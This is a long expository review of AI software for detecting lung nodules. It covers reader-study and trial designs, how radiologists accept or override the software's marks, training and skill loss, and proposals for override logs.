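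Reading first may therefore protect the radiologist in court more than it protects the patient from wrong advice, if Pesapane's results also hold for lung nodules. The juror experiments used short written cases, which are very different from a trial with expert witnesses, and in many countries judges rather than jurors decide such cases. None of these experiments measured what radiologists do when they fear a lawsuit.

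Deleting the software's output would remove some of the pressure on radiologists to agree with it. But the hospital could no longer find out which correct marks its radiologists had dismissed or which nodules the software had missed, and an injured patient would lose evidence. A fairer record would include the output, the program's version, its threshold and its error rates among the hospital's own patients. It could also include the radiologist's reason for dismissing a mark, such as "vessel, continues on the next slices". Nobody has tested whether such a record makes radiologists more willing to disagree with the software.

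### Design choices, from the best supported to the least

1. **Show where the finding is.** Two experiments on chest radiographs favour a box, one over a bare label and the other over an example image. In both, the clearest gain came when the software was right, so a box is no safeguard against false marks.
2. **Explain the software's weaknesses before anyone uses it.** Ewals and colleagues' tutorials clearly improved understanding of a lung-nodule program. Every participant took one, so the effect on decisions is unknown.
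3. **Offer heat maps, but test them on real errors first.** The reduction in Pesapane's experiment was the largest of any display change, but it comes from one mammography study with a fixed order. A hospital could check its own software's heat maps on nodules that the software is known to have missed.
4. **Keep descriptions and example images in the background.** A radiologist could open them when a result is surprising. The two small lung-nodule studies give no good reason to show them every time, and one suggests that they can strengthen belief in a wrong prediction.
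5. **Keep the results on file.** The evidence that deletion reduces errors amounts to about two readings, which is too little to outweigh the loss of the record.
6. **Give the chance of cancer instead of a confidence level.** The case for this rests on arithmetic alone, since none of these experiments compared the two.

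## Testing reader and software together

Software can do well in a test on its own and still help radiologists very little, because they may reject its correct marks or assume there is no nodule where it marks nothing. A hospital therefore needs to know how its radiologists would perform with and without the software. A reader study estimates this by having several radiologists read the same past scans both ways. A randomised trial assigns new patients' scans at random to be read with or without the software. Reader studies are cheaper and can include many cancers, but only a trial measures what happens in daily work.

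### Who reads, and in what order

The readers in a study should resemble the people who will use the software. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence as a Second Reader*, Robert, Sathyamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists and six physicians from other specialties on 300 chest radiographs. Average sensitivity rose from 72.8% to 83.5% with the software, and specificity barely changed. But a radiology department can't use that average to tell how much its own staff would gain, because the other physicians may account for much of the improvement.

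Robert's readers looked at each radiograph without the software and then immediately again with it. This design shows exactly which answers a reader changed after seeing the marks, and it allowed de Hoop and colleagues to count rejected marks. However, the second look may itself help the reader, a problem that Health Imaging's *Detection system helps radiologists quickly, more accurately spot major findings* describes as reader order bias.

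Leaving a gap between the readings prevents an immediate second look at the scans, but the order of the readings can still affect the results. In *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Computational Tomographic Detection of Lung Nodules*, junior doctors read CT scans alone first and with software at least four weeks later. If they had become better at the task in the meantime, that improvement would have been attributed to the software.

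A crossover design accounts for practice by having half of the readers start with the software. Suppose the software truly adds 10 percentage points to sensitivity, and practice adds 5 points to whichever reading comes second. Readers who start alone will seem to gain 15 points from the software, and readers who start with it will seem to gain 5. The average is 10, the true effect. The errors cancel only if practice helps both groups equally, but a reader who remembers a marked nodule from the first session will find it again without the mark. Researchers therefore separate the sessions, usually by two weeks to a month, so that readers forget the images.

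The crossover design makes individual decisions harder to trace. If a radiologist misses a nodule in March and reports it with a mark in April, the mark may have helped, or the radiologist may have read better that day. For software that shows its marks after the radiologist's own reading, a study could combine the two designs. In the software session, readers would record a provisional answer before the marks appeared, and half of the readers would have that session first.

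### What counts as a nodule

Every sensitivity figure depends on someone's decision about which spots are real nodules. In most CT studies, a panel of experienced radiologists decides, and a spot counts as a nodule if the majority agree. Pathology is better for confirming cancers, but few patients with harmless nodules have a biopsy, so researchers usually call a nodule benign if it has stayed stable for long enough.

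The measured benefit of the software can depend heavily on which nodules count. *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance* compared radiology residents with residents from other specialties on emergency chest radiographs. When any nodule counted, sensitivity rose with the software by 33% for the radiology residents and 53% for the others. When only nodules that senior radiologists wanted to examine with CT counted, it rose by 1% and 32%, respectively.

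Years of follow-up can reveal cancers that both the software and the experts missed. Tribuna do Paraná's *IA detecta câncer em quem nunca fumou e resultado surpreende médicos* describes a Hong Kong study of 1,788 people who had never smoked but had a close relative with lung cancer. Radiologists read only the CT scans on which software had found a nodule of at least 5 mm. After a median of 16 months, the software had flagged 94% of the confirmed cancers, but the people it cleared will not have their next scan for two years. The 94% figure will fall if that scan reveals cancers that were already visible on the first one.

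### How test conditions distort the result

Nearly half of Robert's radiographs had a nodule. Researchers choose such samples because a study in which only 1% of scans showed cancer would need thousands of scans per reader to give a useful estimate of sensitivity. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on how common the disease is, but readers' behaviour can. A radiologist who keeps finding nodules will expect more of them and report more doubtful spots.

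The choice of cases also affects the results. In AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening* (2022), Ju Gang Nam, a radiologist at Seoul National University Hospital, objects that many test sets have a high proportion of diseased cases and include only clearly diseased or clearly normal ones. Such sets leave out the scars and odd shadows on which radiologists and software are most likely to disagree. Other studies select unusually difficult cancers, which gives the software more room to improve on radiologists' readings than it would have in practice.

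Readers also know that they are taking part in a test. They may search harder than they do in routine work, or less hard because no patient depends on them. Either change affects readings both with and without software, so comparing the two removes some of the effect. Readers' attitude to the marks is a bigger problem. In a study of new software, they have a reason to examine every mark, but a radiologist who has already dismissed thousands of false marks may barely look at new ones.

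Reader studies often withhold the patient's history and earlier scans, which are among the best means of judging a doubtful spot. The history alone improved radiologists' estimates in Agarwal's experiment. Without such information, radiologists reading without the software perform worse than they would in practice, which leaves more room for the software to help. They also lose their best grounds for rejecting a wrong mark, so the software's errors look more harmful.

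### Sixteen radiologists and 340 CT scans

Schroeder, Cormier and colleagues report one of the larger recent reader studies in *Deep Learning Model with Nodule Indexing Tailored to Early-Stage Lung Cancer Detection* (2026). Sixteen American radiologists read 340 CT scans with and without software, a month apart. Of these scans, 133 had lung cancer, 61 had benign nodules and 146 were normal. The software listed a small preview image and a suspicion score for each suspected nodule at the start of each reading in which it was used.

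Many of the cancers were hard to find. Of the 91 scans with small cancers, 64 came from early rounds of an American screening trial. According to *AI support enhances lung nodule detection*, the researchers chose many early scans on which a later-diagnosed cancer was visible in hindsight. A panel of chest radiologists from several institutions decided which nodules were real.

| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with software |
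|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 58.5% | 72.7% |
| Specificity | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Area under the curve, cancers | 0.652 | 0.761 |
| Reading time per scan | 133 seconds | 116 seconds |

For the area under the curve here, readers get credit only if they point to the right place. The abstract does not make clear which specificity is with software and which is without, so the table follows Yee's *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT*, which gives the lower figure for reading with software.

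The next table applies the study's percentages to 1,000 people, first with cancer as common as in the study and then with 10 cancers, as in a screening programme. The researchers measured sensitivity per nodule, so the table treats each person with cancer as having one nodule.

| Among 1,000 people | Extra cancers found | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 391 with cancer, as in the study | About 56 | About 3 | 0.05 |
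| 10 with cancer | About 1.4 | About 5 | 3.5 |

Yee's rounded specificities, 0.92 and 0.91, would give about ten extra false alarms instead of five. The researchers regard specificity as essentially unchanged, so the number could be zero. Even ten would be reasonable for finding 1.4 more cancers, if that gain held up in practice. The gain would probably be smaller, because screening also involves larger cancers that radiologists find without help.

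The software alone had a sensitivity of 80.4%, with 1.37 false marks per scan. The radiologists' own false positives hardly increased when they used it, so they dismissed nearly all of its false marks. But even with the software, they found fewer nodules than it had marked, and *AI support enhances lung nodule detection* confirms that they did not accept some correctly flagged cancers, particularly those with an unusual shape.

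The published percentages roughly show how often the radiologists rejected useful marks, meaning marks on nodules they had missed, assuming that the sensitivities refer to the same nodules. The software found 80.4% of the nodules and the radiologists alone found 58.5%, so at least 21.9% of the nodules were marked by the software but missed by the average radiologist. With the software, the radiologists' sensitivity was 14.2 percentage points higher. If they withdrew none of their own correct findings, they rejected at least a third of the useful marks. If the software had marked 80.4% of the nodules that the radiologists missed, the rejection rate would be 57%, close to the 55% in Schalekamp's experiment with much older software.

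### Every patient, not a selection

Lemke and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result with chest radiographs. They studied 1,200 consecutive patients at the Technical University of Munich, so the mix of healthy, sick and doubtful cases was that of a real hospital. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that five radiologists with one to six years' experience read all the cases five times, once alone and once with each of four commercial programs. The sessions were 14 days apart, with the cases in random order.

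Three of the five radiologists read faster with software, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case. That would save 10 to 28 minutes a day for someone who reads 100 radiographs. Four of the five also became more confident, but no program consistently improved accuracy. For nodules and for fluid around the lungs, several pairings of a radiologist and a program were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because false positives increased.

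The reference standard may have made the software look worse than it was. The researchers compared the readings with the final clinical reports, and with CT where the patient had one. If the original radiologist had missed a faint nodule and no CT followed, finding it with the software would have counted as a false positive. Many of the extra findings were probably false alarms, but the study can't show how many.

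Another difficulty is that five radiologists, four programs and five kinds of abnormality make 100 combinations to compare. Unless the analysis corrected for this, about five of them would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. The lack of any consistent gain is harder to attribute to the number of comparisons.

Lemke and Schroeder used different images, programs and definitions of a correct answer, so their results don't contradict each other. Lemke's result shows how much of the software's benefit can disappear when researchers include every patient instead of a sample with many subtle cancers. The time saving was the more consistent benefit in Munich, but its value depends on whether the greater confidence that came with it was justified.

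### Two randomised trials

Both main randomised trials took place at Seoul National University Hospital, among people having a general health check-up. Nam's trial, published in full in 2023, covered 10,476 people having a chest radiograph. The hospital's image system randomly assigned each person to a reading with or without software, and one of three radiologists wrote the report. The main outcome was the number of actionable nodules that a CT scan confirmed within three months. To count, a nodule had to be solid and larger than 8 mm, or have a solid part larger than 6 mm.

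*Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the CT trial mentioned earlier for its reading times. Ten chest radiologists read 447 scans with a commercial program and 464 without it. The table gives the results of both trials per 1,000 people.

| Per 1,000 people | Without software | With software |
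|---|---|---|
| Radiograph trial: actionable nodules confirmed by CT | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Radiograph trial: lung cancers diagnosed | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| CT trial: people with any nodule reported | 326 | 529 |
| CT trial: people with an actionable nodule reported | 103 | 169 |
| CT trial: people advised to have a follow-up scan | 74 | 153 |
| CT trial: lung cancers diagnosed | 0 | 0 |

In the radiograph trial, the radiologists found 31 actionable nodules with the software and 13 without it (p = .008), and the rate of false referrals did not differ. Most people with a radiograph that looked normal had no CT, so nobody knows how many nodules the radiologists missed. Unlike a reader study, a randomised trial can still make a fair comparison without a record of every nodule, because chance should have given the two groups about the same number. If more turn up in one group, the readers there have found a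 larger share.

Sixteen people in the software group and eight in the other group had lung cancer. If software made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the trial doesn't show whether the software led to more cancer diagnoses.

The CT trial is harder to interpret because its main results are counts of nodules that radiologists reported, and no panel checked whether the extra ones were real. The program also measured and classified nodules, so it may have moved some into a higher category as well as finding new ones. With the software, radiologists advised about 79 more people per 1,000 to have another scan (p = .04).

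None of the 911 people was diagnosed with lung cancer during about seven months of follow-up. That would be unsurprising in a group this small even if, on average, three in 1,000 such people were diagnosed in that time. The trial therefore can't show whether software finds more cancers, but the software certainly led to extra follow-up. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers ask how much further work such findings would cause where lung cancer is rare.

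The radiologists in this trial were no faster with the software, whereas Schroeder's were 17 seconds faster. The Seoul researchers blame imperfect links between the program and the hospital's image system, and suggest that radiologists also examine output more carefully when it will affect a patient's care. If so, radiologists would read faster in any experiment without real patients than in practice, so departments should be wary of planning staffing around times from reader studies.

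### Half a million radiographs without a control group

The largest recent study has the weakest design. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that the study identified 209 previously undiagnosed lung cancers. According to Origo, a Hungarian news site, 41 hospitals in Hungary, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania ran software on 494,688 chest radiographs between January 2025 and August 2026. Radiologists checked the radiographs that the software flagged and sent 4,288 cases for further tests. Another 245 suspicious findings were still under investigation when the researchers counted the results.

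About one radiograph in 115 led to further tests, which have so far found cancer in about one in 20 of those cases. This yield is plausible for a programme that uses images taken for other reasons. Of the 189 patients whose age was known, 45.5% were under 55 or at least 75, outside the usual age range for screening. This suggests that checking routine radiographs could reach people whom screening does not.

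But "previously undiagnosed" means only that the patient's records showed no earlier diagnosis. Many of these cancers may have been obvious enough on the radiograph that any radiologist would have reported them that day. Because no group was read without software, the software could have added anywhere from almost none to almost all of the 209. The figures also leave out cancers on radiographs that the software didn't flag, and cancers on flagged radiographs that a radiologist dismissed.

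Of the cancers whose stage was known, 44% had not yet spread to distant organs, but without a comparison group the researchers can't say whether that is better than usual. Lidovky.cz's *Evropa urychluje zavádění AI do nemocnic. Česko může přijít o svůj náskok* describes what seems to be an earlier stage of the same project, with 384,000 radiographs and 150 cancers, and names the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb and the software firm Carebot as its organisers. If it is the same project, its organisers have a commercial interest in more lung cancer diagnoses, which makes the lack of a comparison group more of a concern.

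The researchers could have arranged a control group without much difficulty. Hospitals could have started using the software on randomly chosen dates, and the researchers could have compared cancers per 1,000 radiographs before and after each hospital's start date.

### Does finding more nodules help patients?

Finding a nodule is useful only if the patient does better as a result. The German health-care institute IQWiG looked for evidence that AI support helps patients in this way for its 2026 report, *Nutzen von KI-Systemen bei der radiologischen Befundung von Lungenkrebs*. It found no usable studies of AI support for patients with suspected lung cancer. For screening, it found two accuracy studies, which had methodological flaws and contradicted each other. IQWiG concluded that neither benefit nor harm is established.

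In a large American trial relevant to part of the question, published in November 2026, Michael Gould and colleagues compared two follow-up schedules for 34,686 patients with a newly found nodule of up to 15 mm. They randomly assigned groups of hospitals to the schedules, so every patient in a group had the same one. According to Europa Press' *Un seguimiento menos intensivo de los nódulos pulmonares pequeños*, the less intensive schedule followed current guidelines and the more intensive one followed earlier practice. The main outcome was the number of cancerous nodules that grew beyond 2 cm, according to PCORI's *Pragmatic Trial of More versus Less Intensive Strategies for Active Surveillance*.

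| | Less intensive | More intensive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17,841 | 16,845 |
| Lung cancer within 27 months | 273 (1.5%) | 231 (1.4%) |
| Share of these cancers larger than 2 cm at diagnosis | 36.3% | 27.7% |

If the cancers without a recorded size resembled the others, about 5.6 of every 1,000 patients on the less intensive schedule had a cancer larger than 2 cm, compared with 3.8 on the more intensive one (HealthDay, 2026). The result exceeded the trial's limit for how much worse the less intensive schedule could be and still count as good enough, but the difference between the schedules was not statistically significant. More scans may catch some cancers while they are smaller, though the evidence is not conclusive.

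The trial gives some support to finding nodules early, because small malignant nodules often grew during follow-up. But small nodules were rarely cancer, and about 69 patients needed follow-up for each cancer diagnosed. If the 79 extra people per 1,000 in the Seoul CT trial had cancer at the same rate, about one would have it. The true number could well be lower, because those people were having a routine check-up and the software may have added mostly faint or tiny nodules.

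However, doctors already knew about every nodule in Gould's trial. A patient whose nodule the radiologist misses gets no follow-up, so detecting it early could matter more than the difference between the two schedules. It could also matter less, because some slow-growing cancers would never have harmed the patient, and finding them (overdiagnosis) leads to surgery without benefit.

Longer follow-up of a randomised trial could distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis. If the software merely brought forward the diagnosis of the extra cancers in Nam's software group, the other group should catch up over the following years as its missed cancers cause symptoms. If it never catches up, some of the extra cancers were probably harmless. Herdee Luna, an oncologist who commented on the Hong Kong study for Tribuna do Paraná, similarly argues that early-stage diagnoses are not enough without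 data on deaths, overdiagnosis and the burden of follow-up after false positives.

Such data will not be available soon. Syfrah, a clinical trial listing site, describes a planned randomised trial of AI-assisted screening CT that will record deaths among its outcomes and has a target enrolment of 1,120 people. If 1% of them have lung cancer, the two groups together will have about 11 cases, far too few to detect a difference in deaths.

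### What regulators ask for

American device rules come close to requiring a test of reader and software together. Manufacturers of software that marks lung nodules on radiographs must show that readers perform better with it in the population it is meant for. The rule covers only software that does not replace a radiologist's own review. A reader study can meet the requirement, so clearance for sale does not mean that the software helps patients live longer or that it will work equally well in another department.

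The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence, but not necessarily from a reader study. Under the human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act, manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that users can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard the output. These rules did not yet apply to medical devices at the end of 2026. Even when they do, a manufacturer could meet part of them by adding a button for dismissing marks, without anyone measuring whether radiologists dismiss the right ones.

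### A checklist for judging a study

1. **Compare the readers with your own.** Look for radiologists of similar experience, using the software at the same point in the reading. Individual results are worth more than an average, because one or two readers may account for most of the gain.
2. **Find the comparison.** The same radiologists should have read without the software, or chance should have decided which patients' images they read with it. If neither is true, the study can't say what the software added.
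3. **Check the order.** If everyone read alone first, practice or a second look may explain some of the improvement.
4. **Ask who decided the right answer.** An old clinical report is a poor standard for nodules that radiologists tend to miss. The people who set the standard should not have seen the software's output.
5. **Recalculate for 1,000 of your own patients.** Use your own rate of cancer, and put extra false alarms and follow-up scans beside the extra cancers. If the study gives only the number of nodules found, it has left out most of the cost.
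6. **See what information the readers had.** Without the history and earlier scans, they may have relied on the software more than they would at work.
7. **Look for results on the software's mistakes.** The study should give readers' accuracy separately for cancers that the software missed and for false marks. A good overall average can hide a large loss on unmarked cancers.
8. **Look for dismissed correct marks.** The study should give their number as a share of all useful marks, and also count the correct findings that readers withdrew. Without these numbers, a small gain could mean that the software found little or that the readers ignored most of what it found, and a hospital would need better software in the first case and better training in the second.

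## Training readers and tracking overrides in daily practice

Once a hospital has chosen its software, it needs to know which radiologists use it well, whether training can help the others, and whether their habits change over the years. Researchers have not found a reliable way to predict who will benefit, and feedback had no clear effect in the main experiment on judging nodule marks. A department therefore has to measure how its own radiologists respond to the output, by recording overrides and checking whether some of them were correct.

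### Who benefits from the software?

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested whether radiologists gain more from AI assistance if, for example, they are junior or have used similar tools before. They used the readings of 140 radiologists from the experiment that Agarwal and colleagues analysed. The radiologists had estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest radiographs, with and without seeing the software's own probabilities.

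A radiologist's error was the difference, on a scale from 0 to 100, between their estimate and the average estimate of five chest specialists. After a correction for chance, the software's effect on individual radiologists ranged from reducing their error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3 points. These changes are sizeable, since the radiologists' average errors without the software ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

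The researchers then tried to predict each radiologist's gain from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools. They built a model using half of the radiologists, applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. Radiologists predicted to gain more improved by an average of 0.07 points, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated a group that gained 0.47 points from one that lost 0.36. The model's two averages are each uncertain by about 0.3 points, so experience may still matter a little.

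Radiologists' skill without the software was no better at predicting how much they gained from it, although a careless analysis would have suggested that weaker readers gained more. Suppose a radiologist finds 60% of nodules on average, with or without software. Out of 20 nodules, that is 12, but on a bad day without software they might find only 9. If they find the usual 12 when they read the same images with software, they seem to have gained three nodules. The readers who score lowest without software include many who had a bad day, so as a group they will appear to improve even if the software doesn't help.

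To avoid this, Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of images and the gain on another. The apparent advantage of weaker readers then shrank to a level that chance could explain. The result is less certain for lung lesions, the category closest to nodules, because weaker readers gained more in one version of the analysis, but not after the researchers corrected for testing 15 findings.

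The software's accuracy on the image did predict the effect.

| Distance between the software's figure and the specialists' | Average change in the radiologist's error |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points smaller |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 points larger |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 points larger |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 points larger |
| Over 80 | 16.8 points larger |

About four in five estimates fell in the top row, and only 371 in the bottom one. Software figures that were too high also hurt the radiologists' accuracy more than figures that were too low. When the software was 20 to 40 points too high, the radiologists' error grew by 2.9 points, but when it was too low by the same amount, their error shrank by 2.7. Perhaps the radiologists' own estimates were often too high, so a low figure corrected them. The researchers warn against assuming that the software's errors caused these patterns, because the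 images on which software fails differ from other images in many ways.

A department should test each radiologist on images like its own instead of guessing from their experience. It should also check the software's accuracy on its own patients, because radiologists of any seniority can follow a badly wrong figure.

### Feedback after each set of radiographs

De Hoop and colleagues suspected that readers rejected correct marks partly because they had too little experience with the software. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2012) tested whether feedback would help. Five residents and one experienced radiologist read 140 radiographs in four sets of 35. Of these radiographs, 56 had a single nodule of 5 to 15 mm. The detection program marked 32 of the nodules and averaged 1.9 false marks per radiograph.

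The readers looked at each radiograph first without the marks and then with them. After every set, a researcher went through the images with them one by one, showing where the nodule was, which marks were correct and how they had responded.

| | First two sets | Last two sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, reader alone | 65% | 70% |
| Sensitivity with marks | 66% | 70% |
| Specificity, reader alone | 79% | 74% |
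| Specificity with marks | 80% | 77% |
| Correct marks dismissed | 16 | 16 |
| False marks accepted | 10 | 6 |

The readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks, 16 before the midpoint and 16 after. As in the earlier experiments, most of the dismissed marks (25) were on faint nodules. The fall in accepted false marks could be due to chance. Readers found somewhat more nodules on their own in the later sets but also raised more false alarms, so they may just have become more willing to report findings.

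The experiment was a weak test of training, however. The readers had already received feedback once before the second set, so the "before" figures came after some feedback. The experiment also had no comparison group without feedback. Above all, the feedback contained few examples of the useful marks that readers had to learn to recognize. Each set had about eight correct marks among some 65 false ones, and the readers had already found most of the nodules under the correct marks, so a reader probably saw only one or two useful marks in each session.

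Studies of other kinds of imaging suggest that the amount of practice and the kind of image both matter. De Boo and colleagues cite a study of CT scans of the colon in which one day's training raised readers' sensitivity but lowered their specificity, and a mammography study in which performance improved after four weeks. They suggest that people learn to use marks on well-defined lesions, such as polyps, faster than marks on faint ones that they must distinguish from the background. If so, training for chest radiographs should concentrate on faint nodules and include many more useful marks than readers would see by chance.

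### When the software is taken away

Radiologists who use software every day could also lose some of their own skill. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, looked for signs of this in three senior radiologists. The study used 980 chest CT scans that the three had reported before their hospital introduced nodule software. After about 26 months of routine use, the radiologists stopped using the software and each reread their own old scans. They read the scans again after another three months without it.

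| Reading | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original reports, before the software | 370 (37.8%) |
| Just after stopping the software | 260 (26.5%) |
| Three months later | 423 (43.2%) |

These large changes came mainly from nodules of 5 mm or less. The radiologists may have left the search for tiny nodules to the software and needed time to start looking for them again.

But the figures are counts of what the radiologists reported, and nobody established which nodules were real. The missing reports after the software stopped could include false alarms as well as real nodules. The radiologists also did the original readings in ordinary clinical work but both rereadings from the images alone. That difference might explain a fall from the first reading to the second but can't explain the rise from the second to the third, although the radiologists may have remembered some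 scans or realised what the study was about.

The final figure is also higher than the original one. Recovering a lost skill should only bring radiologists back to their starting point, so at least part of the change must have another cause, such as a greater willingness to report tiny spots. The study had three radiologists and no comparison group that kept using the software, so it can't separate these causes. Missing a nodule of 5 mm or less also matters less than missing a larger one, since many nodules that small need no follow-up.

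The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, in which the share of unassisted examinations that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their centres introduced detection software. The periods before and after covered only three months each and involved different patients, so a change in the mix of patients could have contributed to the drop. Together, the two studies justify some care when nodule software fails or a hospital replaces it, but they don't show that radiologists lose their skill permanently.

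### A record of 53,880 lung-clot scans

The largest long-term record of overrides in these studies concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. None of the studies has a comparable record for lung nodules. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected clots, signed by 389 radiologists in one American hospital system. Eight sites introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022. Many of the scans predate it, and its output is available for 53,880 of them.

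When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan up the radiologist's queue and showed an orange alert with a heat map, but radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived. The table converts the paper's percentages into approximate numbers of scans.

| | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags a clot | 4,810 | 940 |
| Software flags nothing | 850 | 47,290 |

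The average radiologist agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it did not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones, but the counts don't establish this. Radiologists overrode the software almost equally often in each direction, about 940 times against 850. The percentages differ mainly because there were more than eight times as many negative results to agree with. Even a radiologist who never looked at the output would agree with far more of its negative results than its positive ones, because most patients have no clot.

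Radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Throughout, they reported a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans the software had not flagged.

Some radiologists also rejected half of the positive results while others rejected almost none, but part of this spread must be chance. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month, which gives around seven flagged scans a year. If every such radiologist had the same underlying rejection rate of 16%, about three in ten would reject none of their seven flags in a given year, and about one in eleven would reject three or more. A department that looked only at yearly percentages might therefore mistake chance variation for a real difference between trusting and sceptical radiologists.

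Seniority again made no clear difference. Women rejected 11.6% of the positive results and men 18.0% (p = .04), but this is weak evidence of a difference because the researchers compared several characteristics.

How often radiologists looked at the software's evidence was less obviously related to their decisions. The researchers recorded whether a radiologist moved the cursor over the alert's key image and divided the radiologists into four groups.

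| Share of alerts the radiologist inspected | Positive results rejected |
|---|---|
| 8% | 19.1% |
| 18% | 12.3% |
| 26% | 9.1% |
| 45% | 19.2% |

People who inspected the fewest alerts rejected the same share as those who inspected the most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group ignored the alerts, while the second examined them and found reasons to disagree. This is only an interpretation, but it is a good reason to record whether a radiologist opened a mark before dismissing it.

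### Learning or growing deference?

The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned when the software was right, or that they stopped questioning it. The rate alone can't distinguish between the two. In a hypothetical example, the software flags 100 scans a year, of which 85 have a clot and 15 do not.

| | Flags rejected | Real clots rejected | False flags rejected | False flags accepted |
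|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| Second year, after learning | 12 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Second year, with more deference | 12 | 7 | 5 | 10 |

Radiologists who have learned still reject most false flags, while those who have become deferential accept most of them. In this example, deference also reduces the number of missed clots from 18 to 7, so a department that tracked only missed disease would see an improvement and overlook the extra false diagnoses. To distinguish learning from deference, the department needs an independent judgement of a random sample of accepted and rejected flags from each year.

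A hospital could also hide the output on some randomly chosen scans until the radiologist had recorded an opinion, to see whether radiologists' unaided accuracy had changed. The share of clots reported without a flag stayed at 2% to 3%, which is slight evidence against deference to the software, because radiologists who deferred to it should also have reported fewer of those clots.

A third possibility is that the flags themselves changed, perhaps because a software update or a different mix of patients reduced the number of false ones. The software flagged 10.7% of scans, so if radiologists had instead started accepting flags they used to reject, they would have diagnosed about 1.9 more clots per 100 scans (18% of 10.7). The researchers saw no discernible change in the rate of diagnosis, which averaged 10.1% before the software and 10.25% afterwards, but monthly rates varied between 7% and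 14%, which could hide such a rise. Four of the eight sites also joined after the first year, so the yearly averages cover different hospitals.

Later scans only partly show whether radiologists were right to reject a flag. Judging from the paper's percentages and test statistics, only 26 patients with a rejected flag had another scan within 30 days. In eight (31%), both the radiologist and the software then found a clot. The software was probably right the first time in some of these cases, though a new clot can form within a month.

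The opposite override is just as hard to judge. Of 48 patients with a clot that only the radiologist had reported, 26 (54%) had a second scan on which neither the radiologist nor the software found one. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment may also have cleared some of the clots. Even among clots that both had found on the first scan, both found only 36% again on the second. Patients who return within a month also probably differ from those who don't.

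### When radiologists were right to disagree

A low agreement rate can mean the software is wrong. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared a nodule program's output with the radiologists' reports for 650 consecutive scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The 18 chest radiologists who wrote the reports could see the output. An experienced chest radiologist then reviewed the scans where the report and the output differed.

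| Comparison with the report | Scans |
|---|---|
| Full agreement | 104 (16.0%) |
| Disagreement only about nodules or features that would not affect follow-up | 206 (31.7%) |
| Disagreement about an actionable nodule | 340 (52.3%) |

The reviewer sided with the original report in all but two of the 546 scans with a disagreement. If the reviewer was right, a hospital that judged its radiologists by how often they agreed with this program would have counted correct reports against them.

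Of the 340 disagreements, only 180 were about detection, while 70 were about size, 50 about which lobe the nodule was in, and 40 about whether it was solid. The 52.3% is therefore not the share of scans on which the program missed or invented an important nodule. The researchers defined actionable nodules as generally 6 mm or more, but their examples of missed actionable nodules include one of 4 mm and one of 2 mm, so some disagreements may have been less serious than the category suggests.

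The review probably also favoured the radiologists. The reviewer could see both the original report and the software's output, and could easily have leaned towards a colleague's reading. Two errors in 546 disputed scans is remarkably few, given how many nodules radiologists miss in reader studies. Nobody re-examined the 104 scans on which the radiologist and the software fully agreed, so a nodule missed by both would have counted as a success. The audit is still a good reason to investigate an override as a disagreement rather than treat it as an error.

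### What to record

An override log for nodules should let a department work out later whether the radiologist or the software was right, and whether the radiologist would have made the same decision without the software. The following design is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. The image system could record most of the entries automatically.

| Entry | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|
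| Software version, threshold and slice thickness | A change in any of them can look like a change in the radiologists |
| Position and score of each mark, and scores below the threshold | Reviewers can concentrate on unmarked scans that nearly had a mark |
| The radiologist's findings before the marks appeared | These identify useful marks and findings the radiologist later withdrew |
| Whether the radiologist opened the mark | Dismissal after a look differs from dismissal out of habit |
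| Final decision, with a reason from a short list | "Vessel", "unchanged since 2023" and "too small to follow up" need different checks |
| What the disagreement was about | A dispute over size is not a missed nodule |
| Later scans, biopsies and cancer diagnoses | These can settle some of the disagreements |

The radiologist's findings before seeing the software's marks are the most valuable entry in a record of overrides. They are also the hardest to obtain, because a department that shows marks from the start has no unaided reading to compare with. Such a department could delay the marks on a random share of scans until the radiologist has finished an unaided reading, so that every patient still gets the benefit of the software.

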